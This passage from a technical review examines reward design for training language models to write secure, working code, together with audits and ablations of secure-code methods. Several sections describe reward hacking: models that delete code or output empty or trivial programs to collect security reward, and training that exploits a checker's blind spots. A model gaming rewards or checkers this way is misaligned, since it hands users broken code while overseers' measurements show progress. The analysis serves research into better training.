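chance that a group teaches nothing = p^G + (1 − p)^G
```

*AMDKernelVault*, which trains models to write programs for AMD's graphics chips, gives an example with a 6 percent success rate and groups of eight answers. In that example, 61 percent of the groups are useless, nearly all because every answer failed.

The same formula applies to an all-or-nothing reward for code that is both secure and working. The success rates below are how often Yao and colleagues' models produced such code before training. The researchers trained with PPO, so the last two columns are calculated for GRPO, not measured in their runs.

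| Model and tasks | Joint rate before training | Useless groups of 8 | Useless groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, general security tasks | 3.7% | 74% | 55% |
| 7B, general security tasks | 11.0% | 39% | 16% |
| 7B, SQL tasks | 58.8% | 1.5% | almost none |

These figures are minimums because they assume that all tasks are equally hard. In the extreme case, a model that always succeeds on 11 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest would learn nothing, since each group would contain only successes or only failures.

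Chambon and colleagues ran into this problem. In one of their 7-billion-parameter runs, the model learned nothing from 40 to 50 percent of the groups at the start of training, and they stopped three runs with strict time limits early because too many groups were uniform. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every answer failed and the model's relative performance. Wasted groups may cause poor results, but the correlation can't prove it, because a weaker model also fails more problems.

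One remedy is to sample more answers per problem, as Chambon and colleagues did. The table shows how much this helps, but doubling the group size also doubles the amount of code to generate and test.

A weighted sum has much less trouble with uniform groups, because programs usually differ in how many tests they pass. It therefore gives small models something to learn from, but may reward them for giving up. A strict gate removes that reward, but on hard tasks it also removes most of the training signal.

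### Credit for compiling and running

Partial credit for intermediate steps is one way to keep a useful reward signal when programs fail their tests. The tasks in *SecureCodeRL* are competitive programming problems, in which a program reads input and must print exactly the right output. About 60 percent of the failures in its benchmark runs were wrong output, and another 25 percent were no output at all, often because the program computed an answer but never printed it. A test-based reward gives such a program zero, the same score it gives gibberish.

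SecureCodeRL therefore raises the functional score in stages. The last column adds the 0.4 that a program earns when Bandit finds nothing.

| How far the program gets | Functional score | Total reward with a clean Bandit check |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse as Python | 0 | 0.40 |
| Parses | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints something | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes half of the tests | 0.8 | 0.88 |
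| Passes all of the tests | 1 | 1 |

The formula weights functionality at 0.6 and security at 0.4, but passing tests accounts for only 0.4 of the functional score. Passing every test is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of the total reward, against 0.4 for security. A program that prints `0` and stops earns 0.76, while one that passes every test but gets the worst possible security score earns 0.60. A gain in security score offsets a loss in test score about 1.7 times as large (0.4/0.24). Since no program can lose more than all of its tests, removing a serious vulnerability always raises the reward, provided the program still prints something. Bandit's findings become a graded penalty, so a minor finding would lower the reward by less than this worst case.

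Partial credit can still be useful. *AMDKernelVault* raised the usable part of the training signal from near zero to about 44 percent by giving credit for code that compiles. SecureCodeRL's problem comes from combining that credit with a security reward that a program earns whether or not it works. If a program had to pass at least one test to earn the security reward, printing `0` would earn 0.36, unless 0 was the right answer to some test.

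SecureCodeRL's pilot tested each version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts. The baseline had only supervised fine-tuning. The other versions also had PPO training, and the last of them continued from an earlier PPO run.

| Version | Parses as Python | Passes at least one test | Clean under Bandit | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 45% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| PPO, simple | 15% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
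| PPO, fresh start | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| PPO, continued | 60% | 5% | 100% | 0.41 |

Bandit found nothing wrong with any of the 80 programs, so each received the full 0.4 for security, including the 17 of 20 programs from the simple PPO version that weren't valid Python. The 5 percent in the last row is one prompt out of 20.

The mean rewards come almost entirely from the security term. They also look too low for the staged reward, since 45 percent of the baseline's programs parse and that alone should bring its average to at least 0.45. The reported means fit a functional score that counts only the tests passed, so they can't show whether partial credit worked. The rise in valid syntax from 45 to 60 percent is better evidence that it did, but the increase is three programs.

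A reward that is the same for every program can't teach a model which programs to prefer, because it drops out when the trainer subtracts the group's average, as in the formula that *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives. Suppose four programs have functional scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, and all have clean security checks. Their rewards are 0.40, 0.52, 0.76 and 0.76, and the average is 0.61. Without the security term, the rewards are 0, 0.12, 0.36 and 0.36, and the average is 0.21. The differences from the average are −0.21, −0.09, +0.15 and +0.15 in both cases. PPO, which SecureCodeRL uses, behaves in much the same way once its value function has learned to predict the extra 0.4.

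This is largely due to the choice of tasks. Competitive programming problems, like those in HumanEval, rarely lead a model to write vulnerable code. In SecureCodeRL's larger benchmark, three untrained models wrote clean programs 96.3, 99.5 and 99.7 percent of the time, and the model with the cleanest code wrote valid Python least often, at 20 percent. Even at 96.3 percent, about three quarters of groups of eight programs would contain no security difference, so a security reward needs tasks on which the model sometimes writes vulnerable code.

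### Similarity in place of tests

Wu and colleagues built such tasks for their system, SecCoderX. They generated about 24,000 prompts designed to lead a model to write vulnerable code, covering 24 CWEs and five programming languages. Writing unit tests for that many prompts would have been too expensive, and they considered language models too expensive or too unreliable to judge whether the code worked. Instead, they compared each new program with the model's answer to the same prompt before security training. They assumed that a program of similar length and structure probably still did the same job.

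The reward has four parts:

```
reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

- Format is 1 if the model puts its code in a marked code block, and 0 otherwise.
- Security is 2 if the trained vulnerability model judges the code safe, and 0 otherwise.
- Length is 1 if the line count is between 30 percent below and 50 percent above the original answer's. It is −0.5 if the program is 30 to 50 percent shorter, and −2 for anything shorter or longer than that.
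- Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares syntax trees, which represent the nested structure of a program. It is the share of the original tree's subtrees that also appear in the new one.

The final product makes this reward partly gated, because a safe program earns the large bonus only if its length is acceptable. The table shows six cases, all with correct formatting.

| Program | Calculation | Reward |
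|---|---|---|
| Safe and faithful, similarity 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Safe, right length, similarity 0 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1 | 6 |
| Insecure but faithful | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 2 |
| Insecure and far too short | 1 + 0 − 2 + 0 | −1 |
| Safe but empty | 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 | −3 |
| Safe but more than 50% longer, similarity 0.9 | 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1.9 | −6.6 |

The formula scores empty code five points lower than code that keeps the vulnerability. But among programs of acceptable length, it weights security much more heavily than similarity. A safe program that shares no structure with the original scores 6, three times as much as a faithful but insecure one. A model could in principle get that score by writing harmless filler of the right length, as long as the vulnerability model classified it as safe.

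The last row shows that, oddly, a safe program outside the accepted length range gets a worse reward the more it resembles the original, because its similarity is multiplied by a negative length score. Wu and colleagues allow more growth than deletion because security fixes usually add code, but the limit is tight for short functions. A repair to a six-line answer can add three lines but not four. A careful fix that keeps all six lines and adds four lines of input checking would therefore score far below the unrepaired program.

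A more serious weakness is that SecCoderX's reward can miss faulty logic in a program with the right structure. Wu and colleagues remove the leaves of the syntax trees before comparing them, because the leaves hold details such as variable names. The sound version of the shop's price function and the version with `OR` in place of `AND` therefore have the same tree, since they differ only in a word inside a piece of text. They also have the same number of lines, and both use placeholders, so a good vulnerability model would judge both safe. SecCoderX would give them the same reward, although only one of them works. Swapping `low` and `high` in the list of values would not change the reward either.

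The original answer can also be wrong. Before security training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 60 percent of the CWEval tests and CodeLlama-7B passed 42 percent. When the original answer is wrong, the reward favours a secure program with the same mistake over one that restructures the code to correct it, so it can raise functional scores only by accident. Wu and colleagues aim only to preserve what the model could already do, and in their tests the average functional scores stayed close to where they started.

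### Constraints and strict priorities

All of these formulas let a model trade one property for the other at some rate. An alternative is to maximise security on condition that functional performance stays above a fixed level. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard way to do this for language models in general. Each condition gets its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the model violates the condition and falls, though never below zero, while the model exceeds the required level. For secure code, the reward would still be a weighted sum, but the weight on passing tests would rise during training whenever the pass rate was below the chosen level and fall when it was above.

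No published training run for secure code seems to use a constraint of this kind or put function strictly before security. The nearest thing is a rule for repairing code after the model is trained. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* describes SecGent, a system in which a model writes one functional test and one security test before it writes the program, then tries to repair whatever fails. SecGent keeps a repair only if one test result improves and the other doesn't get worse, so it rejects any fix that breaks the program, provided the functional test detects the damage.

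That rule can't be used directly as a training reward, because reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each program and the rule doesn't rank every pair. It doesn't rank a vulnerable program that works against a safe one that doesn't, since each does better on a different test.

A weighted sum can impose a strict order if the weight on security is small enough. With *n* tests, the smallest possible loss of function is one test, or 1/n of the functional score. The break-even formula then says that no security fix that costs a test will pay if:

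```
a / (1 − a) < 1 / n,   which means   a < 1 / (n + 1)
```

With eight tests, *a* has to be below one ninth, or about 0.11, for security to decide only between programs that pass the same number of tests. Every test then counts for more than any vulnerability, so one faulty test would be enough to rank a vulnerable program above a safe one.

A small weight like this doesn't necessarily weaken the security signal. By default, GRPO divides each group's differences by their standard deviation, as *Beyond Binary* notes. If eight programs all pass every test and differ only in security, that division cancels *a*, so security has the same influence at 0.1 as at 0.5. But the division also magnifies mistakes. Chambon and colleagues left it out because a single timing error could otherwise dominate a group of equally good programs. A false alarm from a static analyzer would have the same effect.

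## Audits that re-score trained models on the same programs

The reward formulas show when broken code is rewarded, but not how often a method that makes code more secure also breaks it. Several groups have measured this for methods whose developers had tested security and function on separate tasks. They generate new programs with each method and check every program for both security and function. Fu and colleagues re-scored SVEN this way and found that 71.9 percent of its programs were secure but only 29.1 percent were secure and passed their tests, according to *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026).

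None of the audited methods trains a model with a security reward, so the results apply only indirectly to the schemes in the previous section. They are still the most detailed evidence of how code ends up secure but broken.

### Four methods on 2,341 tasks

Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) ran a much larger audit in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, the conference version of their 2025 study. Only two of the four methods they tested involve training on secure code.

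| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| SafeCoder | The model's weights, through fine-tuning on insecure and secure versions of the same functions |
| SVEN | A small trained add-on that steers the model, whose own weights stay fixed |
| CodeGuard+ | The choice of tokens while the model writes, plus security hints in the prompt |
| PromSec | The prompt, which it rewrites until the analyzer Bandit finds no problems |

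The audit covers five open models (CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Mistral-7B and StarCoder-1B) and two commercial ones, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues could try only PromSec on the commercial models, because the other methods need access to a model's internals. They couldn't use PromSec on StarCoder, which can't follow instructions. That leaves 21 pairings of a model and a method.

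Each pairing was tested on two sets of tasks, mostly in Python. BigCodeBench has 1,140 general programming tasks, averaging 5.6 tests each, and SecCodePLT+ has 1,201 security-related tasks, averaging 7.5. A program counted as secure only if CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyzer, Bearer, all found nothing.

Dai and colleagues made two choices that helped CodeGuard+. They corrected its indentation errors before running the tests, and they chose its security constraints after seeing which weaknesses the analyzers had found in the base model's answers, information a developer would not have in advance.

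### Higher security, fewer usable programs

PromSec's original evaluation used GPT-3.5. On BigCodeBench, PromSec improved that model's security scores on two of the three analyzers, but the joint rate fell.

| GPT-3.5 on BigCodeBench | Without PromSec | With PromSec | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure rate, CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.1% | +0.1% |
| Secure rate, Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% | +14% |
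| Secure rate, Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% | +12% |
| Pass rate | 50.8% | 31.7% | −38% |
| Joint rate | 32.2% | 24.5% | −24% |
| SAFE@1 | 44.5% | 38.1% | −14% |

The changes in the last column are recalculated from the scores. Dai and colleagues report that the joint rate fell by 23 percent, which differs from the recalculated figure only by rounding. They also report that SAFE, which gives partial credit, fell by 28 percent. That is twice the fall their own scores give, and the error appears in both versions of their paper. PromSec still made GPT-3.5 worse on both measures.

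GPT-4o lost less. Its pass rate fell from 60.4 to 46.2 percent, but its joint rate fell only from 37.7 to 35.6 percent, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

The conference version adds significance tests for all 21 pairings, and most of the evidence of harm comes from BigCodeBench. On that set, the joint rate changed significantly in 15 pairings, mostly for the worse. PromSec caused the largest losses, cutting the joint rate by more than half on Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. CodeGuard+ raised the rate on CodeLlama and Mistral. Most of the effects are small by the usual statistical convention, and only PromSec on Qwen2.5-Coder has a medium effect.

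On SecCodePLT+, only two of the 21 changes are significant. The tasks are so hard that the rates had little room to fall, and even GPT-4o's joint rate started at 4 percent.

### What happened to programs that used to work

Dai and colleagues took the tasks that each base model had solved and checked the answers to the same tasks after applying a method, because a fall in the joint rate doesn't show which programs the method damaged. They counted the working programs that became secure but broken, separating those that were insecure to begin with from those that were already secure.

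When a working but insecure program becomes secure but broken, the secure rate rises and the joint rate stays the same, because the program never counted toward it. When a secure, working program breaks but stays secure, the joint rate falls and the secure rate stays the same. An evaluation that reports only security would therefore show the first change as an improvement, even though the program no longer works, and would not show the second.

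Each cell below shows the share of programs that became secure but broken on BigCodeBench. The figure before the slash is for programs that had worked but were insecure, and the figure after it is for those that had worked and were secure.

| Model | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19% / 69% | 23% / 73% | 12% / 34% | 13% / 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3% / 34% | 1% / 21% | 1% / 17% | 36% / 77% |
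| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47% / 59% | 14% / 28% | 21% / 40% | 43% / 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% / 72% | 14% / 84% | 0% / 9% | 31% / 62% |
| StarCoder-1B | 40% / 68% | 0% / 53% | 80% / 58% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | not tested | not tested | not tested | 20% / 31% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8% / 17% |

GPT-3.5's published rates can be converted into program counts. Without PromSec, the model solved 579 of the 1,140 tasks, 367 of them securely and 212 insecurely. PromSec turned 43 of the insecure programs and 115 of the secure ones into secure but broken code. The 43 raised the secure rate by almost 4 points even though they no longer worked, and the 115 lowered the joint rate by 10 points.

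The net loss was smaller, since the number of secure, working programs fell by 88, from 367 to 279. PromSec must therefore have produced at least 33 secure, working programs on tasks where GPT-3.5 alone had failed one check or both. But the number of working programs fell by 218, so at least 60 more programs broke without becoming secure.

Several features of these percentages make them easy to misread:

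- Programs that were already secure appear to break far more often, but the counting rule explains part of this. An insecure program has to break and lose its vulnerability to be counted, while a secure one only has to break.
- The table shows losses and leaves out gains. CodeGuard+ broke a third of CodeLlama's secure, working programs and still raised its joint rate.
- A model that answers the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Dai and colleagues have no row in which the base model simply tries again, so they can't separate this kind of chance from the effect of a method. The large falls in pass rate show that chance can't explain everything.
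- Some of the groups are tiny. StarCoder's 40, 0 and 80 percent for insecure programs fit a group of only five, so the striking 80 percent for CodeGuard+ is probably four programs.

The averages that Dai and colleagues print don't match the table either. On BigCodeBench, they give 9.97 percent for working but insecure programs, while the table's 21 figures average 20.6 percent. For programs that were already secure, they give 42 percent, while the figures average 49 percent. The gaps are smaller on SecCodePLT+, with averages of about 11 percent for insecure programs and 37 percent for secure ones.

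Applying a method can also make secure code insecure. One task was to copy data from one spreadsheet to another and return the contents of the copy. On its own, Qwen2.5-Coder used a spreadsheet library. With CodeGuard+, it built a copy command from the two file names and passed it to the operating system, so anyone who controls a file name can run their own commands. On average, 4 percent of secure programs became insecure on BigCodeBench and 7 percent on SecCodePLT+. The highest rate among programs that kept working was 24 percent, for PromSec with DeepSeek-Coder on SecCodePLT+, but it again comes from a small group (10 of 41 programs).

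### How secure code turns out to be broken

To find out what had gone wrong, Dai and colleagues read all 183 DeepSeek-Coder programs on BigCodeBench that had gone from working but insecure to secure but broken. They published the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| What went wrong | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code removed | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 | 143 |
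| Junk output | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Instructions ignored | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Vulnerability still there, but missed by the analyzers | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Other, such as missing imports | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| All programs | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 | 183 |

Across the four methods, removed code accounts for 78 percent of the cases. Junk output is text such as the word "task" repeated over and over, and programs that ignored the instructions did something unrelated to the task.

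A quarter of SafeCoder's cases weren't secure at all. The programs had stopped working and kept a vulnerability that all three analyzers overlooked.

This is the best direct evidence that programs usually become secure and broken through deletion, though it comes from one model and one set of tasks. It also covers only programs that were insecure before. Nobody classified the failures in the larger group of programs that were already secure. Those programs had no vulnerability to delete, so their failures may have different causes.

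Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found subtler failures when they tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues that has both functional and security tests. For one task, PromSec produced a function that reads data from a web request but treats the request as the wrong type of object. The function crashed when the tests called it, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified it as secure. Another task required a function called `create_private_key`. PromSec wrote a script that created a sound key but didn't define the function, so any program that tried to call the function would fail.

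The code looks complete in both cases. A reward that compares length and structure, like SecCoderX's, might therefore not detect the fault, but running the code exposes it.

Security warnings sometimes conflict with the task. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, passed analyzer warnings to models as the models wrote code. In BaxBench, a benchmark of web server programs, the specification requires each server to accept connections from outside its own container so that the tests can reach it. The analyzer Semgrep warns against this setting, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, although they were prompted to put the task first.

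A server that nobody can reach fails its functional tests, but no attack on it succeeds, because the attacks can't reach it. The rate of successful attacks therefore falls even though the code hasn't improved.

### Checkers that disagree about the same code

All of these counts depend on which programs the checkers classify as secure, and the checkers often disagree. On BigCodeBench, CodeQL classified nearly 100 percent of the programs as secure, with or without a security method. The rates from Bearer and Bandit were about 25 points lower for most models. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder, the secure rate was 98.8 percent with CodeQL, 74.8 percent with Bandit and 65.4 percent with Bearer. Bearer raised 200 warnings about weak cryptography alone.

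Whether a method appears to improve security can depend on the checker. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec lowered the security of DeepSeek-Coder's and Mistral's code when measured with Bearer and raised it when measured with Bandit.

Dai and colleagues also read a random sample of 44 programs that Mistral generated with SVEN, and compared their judgments with those of five checkers, two of them language models. Their reported results add up to 42 programs, half of them vulnerable.

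| Checker | Vulnerable programs caught, out of 21 | Secure programs wrongly flagged, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

The analyzers missed most of the vulnerabilities, while Llama flagged every program, so its results could not distinguish secure programs from vulnerable ones. Qwen flagged one program for leaking sensitive data through its logs, although the program had no logging. Because of these false alarms, Dai and colleagues left the language models out of their joint scores.

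Combining the three analyzers helps, but they would still miss at least a third of the vulnerabilities, since they would find only 14 of the 21 even if no two caught the same one. They would also wrongly flag at least 6 of the 21 secure programs. The missed vulnerabilities make the joint rates in this audit too high and the false flags make them too low, by amounts that depend on the model and the tasks.

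A larger hand check points the same way. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had a reviewer label 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each designed around one weakness. A second reviewer labelled a tenth of them and agreed almost completely. The first reviewer judged 61 percent of the programs secure. CodeQL's figure was 80 percent because it caught only 34 percent of the vulnerable programs. Semgrep's figure was 60 percent, close to the reviewer's only because its missed vulnerabilities and false warnings happened to cancel out. It caught only 54 percent of the vulnerable programs, and about half of its warnings were wrong.

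CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026). People had already inspected the CodeQL rules for the study's tasks and had one false alarm and one missed vulnerability fixed. In a hand check of 40 programs, half of them flagged by CodeQL, it was right about 37. It flagged one safe program and cleared two vulnerable ones, so it caught 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs.

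That figure depends on the sample's even split between flagged and unflagged programs. Suppose CodeQL flags only one program in ten, with the same error rate in each group as in the sample. Among 1,000 programs, it would correctly flag 95 vulnerable ones and miss about 90, so it would catch only about half. An analyzer whose rules fit the tasks can still be a useful measure, especially for comparing models on a known weakness, but an evenly split sample overstates the share of vulnerable programs it catches when it flags few programs.

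Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6 percent of the working but insecure programs in the SecEvalPlus part of CodeSecEval. They also compared code written with and without an analyzer's guidance on tasks chosen to trigger warnings. Guidance significantly raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but the gain was significant in only two when measured with a separate security judge that they had checked against human labels. Scoring a method with the analyzer that guided it makes the method look better than it is.

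### A stricter audit and its puzzling totals

To avoid relying on a single checker, Tessa and colleagues count a program as secure and functional only if it passes CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests in the benchmark, CodeSecEval. CodeSecEval has 180 tasks, 67 of them code completion. The rates for SVEN and SafeCoder are based on ten expected outputs for each of those 67 tasks, or 670 in total. Missing and empty answers count as failures, so a model cannot get a high secure rate by returning nothing. All figures below are percentages of the expected outputs.

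| Method | Secure, CodeQL | Secure, Bandit | Secure, GPT-4o | Passed the tests | Reported joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 80.7 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 15.5 |

Tessa and colleagues compare SafeCoder's joint rate of 10.2 percent with a CodeQL rate they give as 54.6 percent. Their own results list 54.6 percent as Bandit's rate and 64.8 percent as CodeQL's, so the gap is wider than they state.

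A bigger problem is that the joint rate is higher than the test pass rate for all three methods. This should be impossible, because a program that satisfies every checker must also pass the tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the joint rate is almost the same as the share of programs that GPT-4o judged secure, so GPT-4o's verdicts probably determined these two rates, and the tests may not have counted at all.

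This makes an objection to the rule more serious. Because every checker must agree, one false alarm rejects a good program, and adding checkers can lower the score but never raise it. GPT-4o, a language-model judge of the kind Dai and colleagues excluded, flagged about nine in ten of the programs SVEN produced. If its false alarms were anywhere near as common as those of Qwen2.5-72B, which flagged 18 of 21 secure programs, the joint rate would greatly understate how much good code there was. Tessa and colleagues spot-checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand but give no error rate.

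The test results don't depend on GPT-4o, and they are lower still, at 3 to 13 percent. But the tests can reject reasonable code. In one task, the model must decode a login token and load it with `cPickle`, Python's unsafe storage format. The test supplies a JSON token, so a function that follows the instructions fails. The test also requires one exact English sentence when someone has tampered with the token.

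Wang and colleagues validated each test suite by checking that a secure reference program passed every test and that an insecure one failed at least one security test. This shows that the tests can distinguish those two programs, but they could still reject other correct solutions.

Counting every program that ran as secure and correct gives a more generous estimate. Tessa and colleagues found that 46 percent of SVEN's expected outputs, 37 percent of SafeCoder's and 60 percent of PromSec's were non-functional. Subtracting the missing answers as well leaves at most 33, 36 and 40 percent, respectively, that could have worked. Faulty tests may have caused some of the failures, but these upper limits are still far below CodeQL's secure rates of 65 to 99 percent.

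Tessa and colleagues describe the 37 to 60 percent as the share of "secure" outputs that don't work, but their results give it as a share of all expected outputs. Among the programs that CodeQL cleared, at least 44 percent of SafeCoder's, about 50 percent of SVEN's and 59 percent of PromSec's did not work. CodeQL therefore cleared a lot of broken code, whatever the exact joint rate was.

The audit by Tessa and colleagues can't show whether the security methods broke that code, because it doesn't report how CodeLlama-7B or the other base models do on the same tasks without a security method. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may fail most of them anyway. Dai and colleagues did test the base models, so their audit is better evidence that the methods cause damage. The audit by Tessa and colleagues mainly shows how misleading an analyzer's secure rate can be.

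### Older methods and reward-trained models

Training with a functional reward penalizes a model for deleting code that the tests need, but none of the methods in these audits does. SVEN and SafeCoder learn from examples of secure and insecure code, and their security training doesn't run the model's own programs. CodeGuard+ doesn't train the model at all.

PromSec comes closest to training on a security reward alone, because it keeps revising until an analyzer reports no more problems. It also had the highest deletion rate, at 58 of 63 programs. That fits Yao and colleagues' report that a model rewarded only for clean code learned to write empty programs. But PromSec's result is little evidence about a model that also earns a reward for passing tests, and no evidence about how large that second reward must be to prevent deletion.

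Reward training could also do worse than these audits suggest. PromSec revises one program at a time without changing the model, while reinforcement learning changes the model over thousands of attempts. If a checker has a blind spot, training can teach the model to exploit it on every task.

The audits are also limited by the models they tested. In the position paper, Tessa and colleagues warn against assuming that results from models such as CodeLlama-7B hold for much larger ones. Dai and colleagues expect their general findings to hold because they attribute the problems to the design of the methods, but their data only partly support this. PromSec damaged code from both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, but it broke 17 percent of GPT-4o's secure, working programs, compared with 31 percent of GPT-3.5's. One method and two models are too few to show whether the damage keeps shrinking as models improve,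 and both models are now several generations old.

The checkers' errors carry over more directly, since many reward schemes use the same kinds of tools. In the hand check, Bearer caught 9 of 21 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 6 of 21 secure ones. If an analyzer with those error rates supplied half of a weighted-sum reward, fixing a vulnerability would raise the security score by only 0.14 on average, so the fix would increase the average total reward only if it broke less than 14 percent of the tests. An empty function would earn a security score of 1, while a secure program would average 0.71 because of false alarms.

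## Experiments that switch reward terms on and off

The audits compare finished methods that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of a particular reward. In an ablation, researchers train the same model several times on the same tasks and change one part of the reward each time, so a large difference in the results should come from that part. Yao and colleagues ran ablations for REAL, and Wu and colleagues ran them for SecCoderX. All the models in these experiments have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

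### Tests only, analyzer only, or both

Yao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder at three sizes (0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), with three versions of each size. The reward was the share of unit tests passed alone for the first version, the detector's output alone for the second, and a combination of the two for the third.

They used two sets of security tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 kinds of weakness, with 655 tasks for training and 164 for testing. It shares its name with Dai and colleagues' set of 1,201 tasks, but the two are separate adaptations of one benchmark. SafeSQL contains only database tasks, 339 for training and 85 for testing. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on SecCodePLT+:

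| Reward during training | Pass rate | Secure rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30% | 39% | 11% |
| Tests only | 78% | 35% | 29% |
| Analyzer only | 34% | 84% | 29% |
| Both | 76% | 83% | 62% |

The model trained only on tests and the model trained only on the analyzer each wrote 47 secure, working programs out of 164. The first wrote another 81 that worked but that the detector flagged, while the second wrote another 90 that the detector cleared but that failed their tests.

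The model trained on the combined reward wrote 101 secure, working programs. It solved four fewer tasks than the model trained on tests alone and wrote one fewer secure program than the model trained on the analyzer alone. It nearly matched the better model on each measure, whereas a real conflict between security and function should have put it clearly between the other two. Most of the trade-off on these tasks therefore comes from leaving one property out of the reward.

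### Rewarding tests alone can make code less secure

On the general security tasks, rewarding only passed tests barely changed how safe the 7-billion-parameter model's working code was. The detector cleared 37 percent of the working programs both before training (18 of 49) and after (47 of 128). On the database tasks, the same reward almost eliminated secure code.

| Model | Secure rate, untrained | Secure rate, tests only | Joint rate, untrained | Joint rate, tests only | Joint rate, analyzer only | Joint rate, both |
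|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 54% | 5% | 20% | 2% | 35% | 69% |
| 3B | 46% | 8% | 27% | 6% | 55% | 85% |
| 7B | 88% | 6% | 59% | 4% | 64% | 86% |

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 55 working programs for the 85 tasks, and 50 of them were secure. After training on tests alone, it wrote 74 working programs, of which 3 were secure. The pass rate, which does not measure security, rose by 22 percentage points.

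Ordinary unit tests don't expose SQL injection, so the reward didn't favor keeping the placeholders. But that alone doesn't explain why the three models, which started with secure rates between 46 and 88 percent, all finished between 5 and 8 percent. This looks more like a consistent push toward injectable code than random drift. Injectable code probably makes the tests easier to pass. When a search has several optional filters, for example, joining pieces of text is simpler than keeping a list of placeholders matched to a list of values. This explanation is a guess, since Yao and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

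The effect is weaker elsewhere. On SecCodePLT+, training on tests alone cut the secure rate from 36 to 14 percent for the smallest model, but only from 34 to 28 percent and from 39 to 35 percent for the larger two. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment on 519 algorithm problems called APPS+, where the second property was maintainability, checked with MyPy, a tool that finds missing or inconsistent type information in Python. There the reward for tests lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's quality score only from 15.8 to 15.0 percent. A property left out of the reward may stay roughly the same or collapse, and which of these happened can't be determined from the pass rate.

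On database tasks, shown in the last columns of the table, the analyzer reward raised the joint rate at every model size, even without any reward for working code. The 3-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 27 to 55 percent. Many of its queries already worked, and they all needed the same security fix.

### How much function a security reward destroys

Yao and colleagues summarise the analyzer-only runs as producing safer but less functional code. Compared with the untrained model, this is true in eight of the nine settings they tried, but the drop in functionality varies widely.

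| Model | Pass rate on SecCodePLT+, before and after | Pass rate on SafeSQL | Pass rate on APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13% → 7% | 41% → 35% | 20% → 4% |
| 3B | 28% → 16% | 60% → 55% | 50% → 47% |
| 7B | 30% → 34% | 65% → 64% | 59% → 56% |

The smallest model lost about half of its working programs on SecCodePLT+ and more than three quarters on APPS+. The largest model's pass rate rose on SecCodePLT+ and fell by at most 3 points on any other benchmark. This fits the reward calculation, in which giving up is most advantageous for a model whose attempts to solve the task usually fail.

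The early experiments on PurpleLLaMA tasks ended with a model that wrote only empty code, but none of the nine runs did. Yao and colleagues don't discuss the difference. They trained with a low learning rate and a penalty for moving far from the original model, which may have kept the larger models close to their original behavior. It isn't clear whether the early experiments used the same settings. A longer or more aggressive run might still end in empty code.

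The combined reward also lowered the smallest model's scores more. On SecCodePLT+, that model's pass rate was 59 percent, compared with 73 percent with the tests-only reward, and its secure rate was 80 percent, compared with 93 percent with the analyzer-only reward. At 3 billion parameters, the drops were 3 and 5 points. On SafeSQL, the combined reward reduced the number of working programs by one out of 85 at every model size.

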